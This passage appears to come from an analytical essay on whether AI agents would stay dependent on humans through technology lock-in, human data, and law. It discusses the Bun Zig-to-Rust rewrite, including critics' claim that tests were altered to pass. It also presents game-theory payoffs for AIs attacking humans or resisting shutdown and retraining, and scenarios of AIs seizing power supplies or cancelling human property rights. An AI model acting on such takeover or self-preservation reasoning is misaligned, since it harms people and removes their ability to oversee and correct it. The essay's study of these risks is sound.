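The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each keeps the technology it chooses. Buyers' preferences differ, but every purchase makes a technology more valuable to later buyers. This can happen because makers improve the technology with experience, or because users benefit when others use it too, which economists call a network effect.

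Suppose the choice is between petrol and steam cars. Town drivers value a petrol car at 10 and a steam car at 6, farmers value them the other way round, and each sale adds 1 to the value of that kind of car. If drivers have already bought P petrol cars and S steam cars, a town driver chooses steam only when

6 + S > 10 + P,

so steam has to be at least five cars ahead. A farmer chooses petrol only when petrol is at least five ahead. Until then, sales depend on who happens to arrive next, and one kind of car takes a lead of five after 25 sales on average. From then on everybody buys it. Each kind wins half the time, and somebody who knew every driver's tastes still couldn't predict which.

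The worse technology can also win by chance. If town drivers valued petrol at 14, petrol would be the better choice for drivers as a whole, but steam would still win 5 times in 14.

Lock-in can happen even without chance. Suppose all drivers are alike, and a petrol car is worth 10 to them at first and gains 1 with each petrol car sold, while a steam car starts at 8 and gains 3 with each steam car sold. The first driver buys petrol, and so does everyone after. After 20 sales a petrol car is worth 30, but a steam car would have been worth 68 if those drivers had bought steam. To get the next driver to choose steam, a government would have to pay more than 22, and that amount rises with every petrol car sold.

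Arthur's buyers can't act together, but AI agents may find it easier to do so. Suppose 100 agents use a message format worth 6 to each of them plus 1 for every user, and a better format is worth 10 plus 1 for every user. Each agent now gets 106. An agent that changed format alone would get 11, but if all of them changed at once, each would get 110. People seldom manage such a change, because somebody has to persuade all the others. A hundred copies of one model might do it with a single update. A cheap translator between the two formats would also help, because an agent could then change alone and still reach the rest. Neither a joint update nor a translator helps much when the old technology is better only because engineers have spent decades improving it.

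### The dispute over QWERTY

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in, though Arthur had used it too. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to make his machine's typing bars jam less often. Remington made about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. Typewriters later stopped jamming, but QWERTY stayed, even though August Dvorak's 1932 layout was reportedly 35 per cent faster.

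*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Much of the case for the Dvorak layout rests on a 1944 US Navy study, which reported speed gains of up to 75 per cent, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that explains Dvorak's claims at length, concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best.

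The US General Services Administration commissioned a more careful test in 1956. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong retrained a group of typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave equally able typists extra practice on QWERTY while the Dvorak group continued training, and found no advantage for Dvorak. The groups were small, and critics have accused Strong of bias.

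If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who types four hours a day and becomes 35 per cent faster saves about an hour a day and recovers that time in roughly 100 working days. Employers would have had good reason to pay for the retraining. If the gain is 5 per cent, recovering the time takes more than two years of work, and many typists will have left by then. Hardly anybody switched, which is what we would expect if Dvorak were slightly better than QWERTY or no better.

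So the most famous case of lock-in does not show people stuck with something much worse, though lock-in probably still exists. Arthur mentions that some early clocks, such as the one Uccello made for Florence cathedral in 1433, ran anticlockwise, and that this convention disappeared after about 1550. Clockmakers lost nothing by settling on one direction. But if standards survive mainly where the alternative is only a little better, they will keep AI agents on human-built infrastructure only as long as the agents have little to gain by leaving.

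### Why old software stays in use

Software offers better evidence of expensive lock-in. Banks, insurers and governments still depend on COBOL, a business programming language that dates from around 1960. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that nearly 40 per cent of the world's banks use COBOL systems.

Nobody has a reliable count of COBOL code. The Stack reports that a survey for Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools, put it at more than 800 billion lines, compared with Reuters' estimate of 220 billion in 2017. TechChannel gives 250 billion, extrapolated from a 2021 survey by the Open Mainframe Project. The amount of code can hardly have almost quadrupled in about five years, so the estimates must differ mostly in method. Even the lower figures would make COBOL one of the largest bodies of old code in existence.

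One reason old mainframe software persists is that nobody fully knows what it does. Cognizant's *AI has changed the economics of mainframe modernization* (2026) notes that much of what these systems do is recorded only in their code or remembered only by retired engineers. Suppose a bank's program drops fractions of a cent when it pays interest, and a new program rounds to the nearest cent instead. The difference averages half a cent per account, or $50,000 each time the bank pays interest on ten million accounts. If a tax program written in 1985 expects the old figures, its totals will also stop matching.

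Replacing such a system is also risky. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform in 2018, many couldn't get into their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In the Micro Focus survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they would rather modernise their COBOL than replace it (IT Jungle, 2022). Keeping it is expensive too. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that banks spend up to 85 per cent of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running.

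### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

AI is now reducing the work needed to switch programming languages. The most detailed case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used the AI model Claude to move 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had kept crashing Bun. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

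He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows then ran over the 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. One instance translated a file, at least two others checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and left some 1,600 compiler errors, which took another 12 hours to fix. Most of the remaining time went on getting the new version to pass Bun's existing tests, which could check either version because they were written in a third language.

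Sumner puts the cost of the rewrite from Zig to Rust at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the AI bill was a little over a fifth of their wages, though this leaves out Sumner's own time. The year mattered more to him than the money, because Bun would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features, and he says his team would never have done it. By the stay-or-switch rule, the switching cost fell enough for Bun to leave Zig when it would otherwise have stayed. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded more generally that "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN", and added that Bun could now discard Rust just as easily.

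Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, which are things that worked before it and then broke. In one, a necessary step sat inside a check. Zig runs the contents of such a check in every version of a program. The Rust equivalent looks almost identical, but Rust leaves its contents out of the version that users get, so the step silently disappeared.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that passing the tests proves little, because the same tests had missed the bugs Sumner complained about. Kelley created Zig and isn't neutral either, but he is right that tests only find the mistakes their writers thought of. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics who say that the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that the developers skipped or deleted none, but that doesn't rule out their having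 altered some.

Eleven days is also how long it took to adopt the new code internally. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, fourteen weeks later, and Piirainen lists several missed dates before it in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Some of that delay probably came from new features unrelated to Rust.

Still, the result works outside Bun's own tests. Prisma, a database company, had run into memory leaks and connection failures with the old version. It tested the Rust version, found that these problems were gone, and put it into production. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files from the port in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

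### Whether COBOL is as easy to leave

Bun had thorough tests and a creator who knew the code, but many COBOL systems have neither. The evidence on them is more modest. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL*, Kalohia (2026) reports that AI made the analysis of 3.4 million lines of old code a little over three times as fast. That is useful because understanding an old system often used to cost more than rewriting it, according to a manager at the IT services company Kyndryl who spoke to Computer Weekly for *Agentic AI speeds up mainframe modernisation, but human experts remain key*.

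Translation of COBOL has improved. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to write COBOL, while a model trained specially for it translated COBOL into Java correctly in about 84 per cent of test cases. It was correct in only about 35 per cent from Java to COBOL, so translating code out of COBOL appears to be easier than translating it back. In October 2026, OpenAI published its own tests, which its newest models mostly passed. But Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, thinks that translating the code is only half of the job, and that preserving the business rules and exact arithmetic is the harder half.

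Checking a translation is also difficult because, as *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out, no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Proofs are possible in special cases, but the tools for them can't yet compare COBOL with Java. AI models that judge translations also often lack enough information about the IBM software around the COBOL, so experts still have to review the work.

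Companies are still planning to replace old code on a large scale. PYMNTS reports that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, intends to replace nearly all of its old code within two years. If it succeeds, the result will be better evidence about lock-in than any benchmark.

### Whether agents would keep human standards

So far, AI agents mostly use technology that people already had. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in late 2024 and other AI companies adopted in 2025, connects AI systems to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and divide up work. Both send structured text that programmers can read, and can do so over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Arthur's model would predict this, because nearly every server and firewall can already handle HTTP, while a new protocol would start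 with no users. But people designed both protocols, so the choice is better evidence of how engineers choose than of how agents would.

In the Bun port, agents working together shared the translation guide in English, kept a table of memory rules for other instances to consult, and recorded their changes with git, a tool human programmers use to combine their work. At first they kept undoing each other's changes, because some git commands affect everyone who shares a set of files. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, so the agents changed how they used git rather than replacing it.

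Agents can also drift away from human conventions that nothing requires them to follow. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained pairs of negotiating programs against each other and found that their messages stopped being normal English. The training rewarded good deals but not grammar. The researchers kept the language readable by training only one program of each pair at a time. Agents that exchange millions of messages might save money by using a shorter code with each other, and they could still use English with people because translating costs little.

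If AI agents keep using human standards, their reasons may have little to do with people. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most proposed changes to Bun came from people prompting Claude, and that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude". In one month an automated account made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner made 790. The project still uses git, English and a website built for human programmers, while people do a shrinking share of the work.

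COBOL is a partial exception, because companies that kept it also had to keep people who understood it. Those people had bargaining power because the code was hard to read, and AI tools are now making it easier to read. A standard such as HTTP gives its designers no such power, because anyone can learn it from its documents. English would tie agents to people only to the extent that agents used it to deal with people. Scholars across Europe wrote to one another in Latin for more than a thousand years after the western Roman empire fell, and their use of it did not benefit the Romans.

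## Dependence on human data

The models that AI agents run on learned English from text that people wrote, but the agents could keep writing it if every English speaker disappeared. How far their reliance on human data ties agents to people depends on whether they need a stock of data that somebody has already collected, such as a copy of Wikipedia on a disk, or a continuing flow of new data, such as next year's articles. A copied article stays useful after its author dies, so needing the stock gives AI agents no reason to keep authors alive, though needing the flow might.

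Even if AI agents still needed new human data, that need would tie them to humans less closely than their need for electricity does. A model stops running without power, but without new data it can keep using what it has already learned, and it falls behind only as the world changes or rivals improve. People who withheld their data could slow the development of better models, but they couldn't shut down existing ones.

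### Models that learn from other models

The best-known evidence that AI models still need human data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) adopts their design, in which only the first model learns from human data and each later model learns from the output of the one before it. Over the generations, rare cases disappear from the models' output.

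Suppose one story in a thousand mentions a heron, and each model writes a thousand stories to train the next. The chance that none mentions a heron is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, herons will be missing from the training data of the next model and every later one. Bacteria lose their undamaged genes in much the same way, through a process called Muller's ratchet.

Common cases also become more alike. A simple model might be a bell curve fitted to the heights of 100 people. It generates 100 new heights, the next curve is fitted to those, and so on. With the standard method, each refit shrinks the variance (a measure of spread) by 1 per cent on average, so about 13 per cent is left after 200 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) gives the end state as a single point, which here would mean that every generated height was the same.

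But developers don't have to discard the human data after training the first model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of very simple stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, later models got steadily worse, and by the eighth round one produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the models' errors stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

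A simple mathematical model shows why. Let the first model's error be 1. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds another 1, and the error after n generations is n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation i is only 1/i of the total. Because the errors are squared, it adds 1/i², and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

After 100 generations the error is 100 with replacement and still below 1.64 with accumulation.

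GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so strictly speaking the experiments tested the value of keeping the first dataset, whether or not humans wrote it. In a separate test on pictures of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and later models seemed to stop drawing glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes the hopeful reading and finds that mixing in synthetic data generally does harm unless its share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Training on a mixture can therefore give worse results than training on human data alone, even if the errors don't grow indefinitely. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents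 collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models but that exceptions exist, and according to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

Accumulating data doesn't require new human writing, because the same human files can be used to train every generation of models. Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep an archive and to know which pages in it people wrote. Newer pages are harder to sort. 24tv.ua's *Мертвий інтернет близько* reports a 2026 study in which the Pew Research Center ran a detector over nearly 500,000 English web pages. The detector flagged 9.6 per cent of all the pages as AI-written, and 35 per cent of those published since ChatGPT appeared. Such detectors make mistakes, so both figures are rough. Developers can avoid the problem by using older copies of the web, but those copies don't cover anything that has happened since.

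### When public text runs out

Developers may also want more human text than exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that a single training run will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and at that rate they would pass 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The size of the stock is uncertain, and Silicon Canals gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (August 2026) still cited the 2026–2032 forecast.

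Training on text doesn't use it up, so "running out" is a slightly misleading phrase. The limit is on how much the training data can grow, and people could do little to raise it by writing more. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the searchable web grows by at most 10 per cent a year. Ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, about as much as five million of those typists would.

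Developers therefore have good reason to get more out of the human text they already have. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains models to write new training text from a fixed collection of human text, and stresses that the new text must stay faithful to its source. This makes the existing collection more valuable without creating a need for the people who wrote it.

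New human writing may still matter for what it contains. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. The number fell below 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release, and 爱范儿 notes that old answers go out of date without new questions. However, an AI agent investigating why a new version of a program crashes can also run the program.

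### Learning without human examples

Go provided the first clear case of an AI system performing better without human examples. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on expert games before letting it practise against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In October 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. It searched ahead for good moves, and a neural network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

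A computer can score its own practice games of Go because the rules determine who wins. Much of programming can also be checked automatically. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents exercises based on short programs, and a computer runs the programs to find the correct answers. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the model may have to work out the output for 4, find the input that gives 11, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The computer rejects programs that don't run or that give different results when run again with the same input.

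The "zero" applies only to the exercises. The model that invents them first learned from a large stock of human text, which AlphaGo Zero never needed. The system therefore still depends on what people wrote in the past, but it can practise without new material from them.

Much of the evidence about how leading developers train their 2026 models comes from their suppliers, because the developers publish few details themselves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes software as unusual because a machine can test whether code works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Nobody has an objective test for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work that can serve as a test.

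Models can't yet reliably do this judging themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models trying to improve their own text usually stop making progress after a few rounds, and that their reflection can reinforce a mistaken belief.

### What developers pay for human judgement

Spending on human judgement is growing quickly. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that put AI companies' spending on expert data at over $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five firms. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train models, was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day in February 2026, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* later reported that Mercor claimed to pay over $4 million a day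 and that its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put demand at three to four times what the company could supply.

Pay for AI trainers varies widely. The average in the wider industry is $31 an hour, while Mercor pays an average of $111 and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

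These payments show that developers need a steady supply of human judgement now, but they are weaker evidence that the need will last, because much of the work can be reused once it is done. Foody himself has written that people will teach an agent to do a task once so that it can do it a million times. If a lawyer paid $400 an hour spends five hours writing criteria for a good contract, the criteria cost $2,000. If the developer then uses them to grade a million drafts, they cost a fifth of a cent per draft, and the lawyer earns nothing more.

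Developers then need harder problems, which are increasingly difficult to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models, told an interviewer that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, and that ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour.

The work also offers little support for the treatment premise. 凤凰网 describes Katya, a writer who lost her previous work to AI and took a job through Mercor writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped without warning after two days and never resumed. Her skill was in demand, but a client could easily replace her with someone else who had it.

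Suppliers can lose customers just as suddenly. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures showing that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of large AI models. Meta had nevertheless suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident. Mercor has also bought a company that builds simulated software environments, where models can practise tasks with less human grading. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* describes such suppliers as important but "not absolutely crucial".

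### Recordings for robots

Robots need data that isn't on the web. A robot can get the instruction to stir soup from a recipe, but it also has to know how to hold the spoon and how hard to push. For decades people taught robots by operating them remotely, which is expensive. Simulations are cheaper but less effective, according to Antena 3's *A apărut un job nou și face furori*. Companies have therefore begun paying people to wear cameras while they cook and clean.

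*How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes Micro1, a company that sells video for training robots. About 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, and one of its executives thinks robots will probably need "billions of hours". At that rate, collecting one billion hours would take over 500 years. Micro1's estimate may be too high, since it sells this data, but AI developers are buying such data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that another supplier has three leading AI labs as customers.

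The need for a billion hours of video may not last, because buying that much may be affordable. In Los Angeles, the rate is about $80 for two hours of usable video, according to Jacobs' *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*. In Chennai, a worker earns about $3 an hour, according to Gulf News' *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots*. One data company finds only half its footage usable, so a billion usable hours would cost about $6 billion in wages at the Chennai rate, less than AI companies spent on expert data in 2025. At the Los Angeles rate, they would cost $40 billion.

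Every recording of human work adds to the stock of data for training robots. Once robots work well enough to practise unsupervised, sensors can check the results of many physical tasks, such as whether a drawer has closed or a pump is running. Data on skills that factory workers have never written down or filmed may take longer to collect.

### Data that could bind

A need for data could tie AI agents to people only if the agents needed a steady supply, only people could provide it, and old data soon lost its value. Go, much of mathematics and most programming don't meet these conditions because machines can check the answers. Household chores and routine legal drafting probably meet them for now, but each recording of a chore or set of criteria for judging a draft brings agents closer to no longer needing human data.

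An AI agent needs current data on what people want only if it serves people or has to persuade them. Archives can't settle what people will prefer next year, because tastes in music change, patients disagree about which side effects they can bear, and voters change their minds. A company that sells songs to humans therefore has to keep asking what they like, but an agent whose only goal is to keep its data centres running does not. Since the need for this data follows from a partnership with humans, it can't also be the reason for having one.

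Where agents need human data, they have some reason to treat people decently. If no program can check whether a legal opinion is good, it is hard to catch an expert who gives a careless or dishonest one. An agent could reduce that risk by having several people grade the same work, much as data companies already pay reviewers to check others' writing.

An AI agent that depended completely on human opinion could get most of what it needed from about 10,000 people, provided it chose them at random. A sample of that size gives the share of people who prefer one thing to another, accurate to within about one percentage point, and it needs to be hardly any larger for a population of eight billion than for one of a million.

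## Dependence on human law, money and institutions

Even an AI agent with all the data it wanted would have to buy electricity, and the power company would want a customer it could bill and, if necessary, sue. At present that customer has to be a person or an organisation. Some writers hope that AI agents' need for courts, contracts and banks will protect humans. If agents and humans relied on the same laws, agents that robbed humans would weaken the laws that protected their own property. This argument supports the treatment premise. It also covers more people than the argument that agents need human repair crews, because property law protects a retired teacher's house as well as an engineer's.

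### What institutions offer AI agents

Suppose one AI agent offers to design a cooling system for another. If it delivers the design first, the buyer may not pay, and if the buyer pays first, the design may never arrive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assigns payoffs to this problem. Each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no trade takes place. If a court makes cheats pay damages and legal costs, the payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 2, and both sides then do better by keeping the deal.

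Contracts are of little use without other institutions. Property law lets an agent keep what it earns, and money lets it sell to one party and buy from another. Courts and police protect an agent from stronger ones that might take its computer chips rather than trade for them. An agent could guard its own machines and deal only with partners it already trusted, but it would miss out on a lot of trade.

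In 2026 the law gives AI agents no property or contract rights of their own. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, explain that an AI system is its owner's property, however capable it is. When a shopping agent orders a printer, the contract is between the shop and the person or company the agent works for. If the agent made a deal for itself, the other party could break it without penalty, and the owner could take whatever the agent earned or delete the agent.

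An agent that wanted its own money would therefore need a person or company to hold it, and would have to trust them not to keep it. This gives humans some power over AI agents, but one cooperative person with a bank account might be able to hold money for thousands of them. Legislators could also remove the need by changing the law. They have already let companies, which aren't people either, own property and sign contracts.

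Courts would need a way to enforce the law against AI agents. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out that judges are used to giving orders to people and companies and punishing those who disobey, but ordering a robot not to do something will often be difficult. For now, a judge can give the order to the robot's owner. An AI agent with no owner would be easier to hold to its promises if it had money that a court could take.

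### The argument for living under one law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about the values of future robots than about whether robots and humans share laws that both accept. He compares humans, once robots far surpass them, to retirees choosing a country to live in, who want low prices and safety from theft but have little reason to study the inhabitants' beliefs. Human work may be worth little by then, but people could live well on what they own if robots respected their property.

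This version of the argument doesn't require humans to be useful, so it needs another reason for robots to leave them alone. Hanson gives several in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a reply to readers who expected robots to exterminate humans. Most people could already band together to rob retirees or the idle rich, and they don't. The robbery would be hard to organise, and the victims might hear of it early and retaliate. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, so many of the robbers would have to fear being the next victims. The victims would also have friends, customers and relatives among the rest of the population.

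Hanson accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wants artificial minds to live and work among humans, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He thinks treating artificial minds as property might be especially unwise.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein also want to give AI agents legal rights, and use game theory to explain why. They consider AI systems that have roughly human ability, have different goals from ours, and could do serious damage. "Attack" means trying to permanently disable the other side. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

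| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Humans face the same payoffs. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

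A law against deleting AIs helps only under some assumptions. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans then put the AIs to work for human ends instead of destroying them. The AIs will obey only if obeying brings them more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if it brings them more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. A total of 5,000 is enough, but 3,999 would not be. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans could gain by breaking it later.

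Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A treaty promising not to attack would be worthless, since no court could enforce it against the winner of a war. But humans and AIs could make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design, and ordinary courts could enforce each one. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, each side earns 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

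The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally only mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the deals come fast enough. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, trade has to bring in 500 a year for ever to be worth 5,000 today. One deal a week brings in 156 a year, worth 1,560 today, so at that pace peace would never be the better choice, however long the trade lasted. The two sides would need at least 167 deals a year.

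Even very profitable trade doesn't rule out war. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000, each side does well to keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. Contract rights make peace possible, and more trade makes it easier to reach, but both sides still have to expect it. Salib and Goldstein think law can help create this expectation by giving everyone an obvious rule to follow.

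There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But in these cases, neither side could copy its own workers or expected to be able to do without the other side's workers soon.

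### When trade with humans would end

Contracts can keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. Humans could sell their land and machines only once, so Salib and Goldstein rely on human work staying valuable because of comparative advantage, the reason Noah Smith gave. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better, because running a robot would take computing time away from something it valued more.

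The argument fails if the AI's scarce resource is one that people also need. People can live without AI chips but not without energy or food. An AI short of electricity would be competing with towns for power, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let humans starve. Humans are therefore safer when chips are scarce than when energy is. Which is scarcer could change within a few years, for instance if chip factories expanded faster than power stations.

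The game also treats all AIs as a single player. If there were many, they could rob humans and go on trading with one another, losing only their trade with humans. If they made 1,000 deals a year among themselves and 10 with humans, they would keep 99 per cent of their deals.

### Keeping the rules and dropping the people

AI agents could want courts and contracts without wanting humans to benefit from them. Humans run the legal system as judges and clerks, and it also protects their rights. AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and might eventually make court decisions too. Courts could then enforce a contract between two AI agents without a human judge.

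Legal systems have also refused to protect some of the people living under them. An excerpt in Fortune (2015) about robots and liability describes the American slave codes, a separate body of law that mostly treated slaves as property and gave them little protection, especially from their owners. Free people could still buy land, borrow money and sue one another. Plantation owners depended heavily on slaves' work, and the law helped them force slaves to do it. Neither the owners' dependence nor a legal system that worked for free people secured decent treatment for slaves.

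In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition seized the assets of people it accused of secretly practising Judaism, many of them merchants, and used the money to find more victims. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who says that this also hurt people the Inquisition had not accused. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. This supports Hanson's view that robbing one group damages trade for others. But the damage didn't stop the Inquisition, which was largely independent and kept the proceeds while others bore much of the loss.

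Germany in the 1930s is a harder case for Hanson, because German Jews were well integrated, with colleagues, customers and relatives among other Germans. The government took much of their property through taxes and decrees, while ordinary contract law still worked for most other people. A reader of Hanson's post objected that genocide is not rare, though he added that it may now kill a smaller share of humanity than it used to.

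Hanson could reply that slavery supports his advice, since slaves were the kind of segregated group he had warned about, and that an occasional failure of integration doesn't make segregation safer. Portugal's losses also suggest that people who rely on a legal system have some reason to defend a minority's rights under it. But that reason weakens when everyone can see whose rights are at risk. A white planter had little fear that the slave codes would make him a slave. The line between humans and AI systems might be just as clear, so agents could cancel human property rights without worrying much about their own.

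AI agents might still worry about the reason given for robbing humans. Suppose a court decided that humans could lose their land because they used it less productively than AI agents would. Today's best AI model may be obsolete in two years, and the same rule would then let newer models take its property. Older models, and any model that expected to become old, would therefore have reason to oppose the decision. This is perhaps the best point in Hanson's favour, because AI systems become obsolete much faster than people do. The argument wouldn't hold if a model cared only that its successors got the land, or if the rule applied only to humans.

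Integration can make a rule cancelling human claims messier to apply. If AI agents had bought half their sites from people, owed money to pension funds and shared companies with human partners, the rule would put many of the agents' own contracts in doubt. But a new law could confirm all past sales and cancel only what humans still owned. The most promising time to build these connections is before AI agents have the power to write such a law.

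### Gradual disempowerment

Hanson, like Salib and Goldstein, considers what AI agents might do to humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their own institutions even if no AI system ever attacked anyone. People influence governments and firms openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do most of the work, so governments and firms have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we easily overlook this second influence because we have never seen a society without it.

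Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated weapons would remove the risk of refusal, and AI surveillance might stop the protest from forming.

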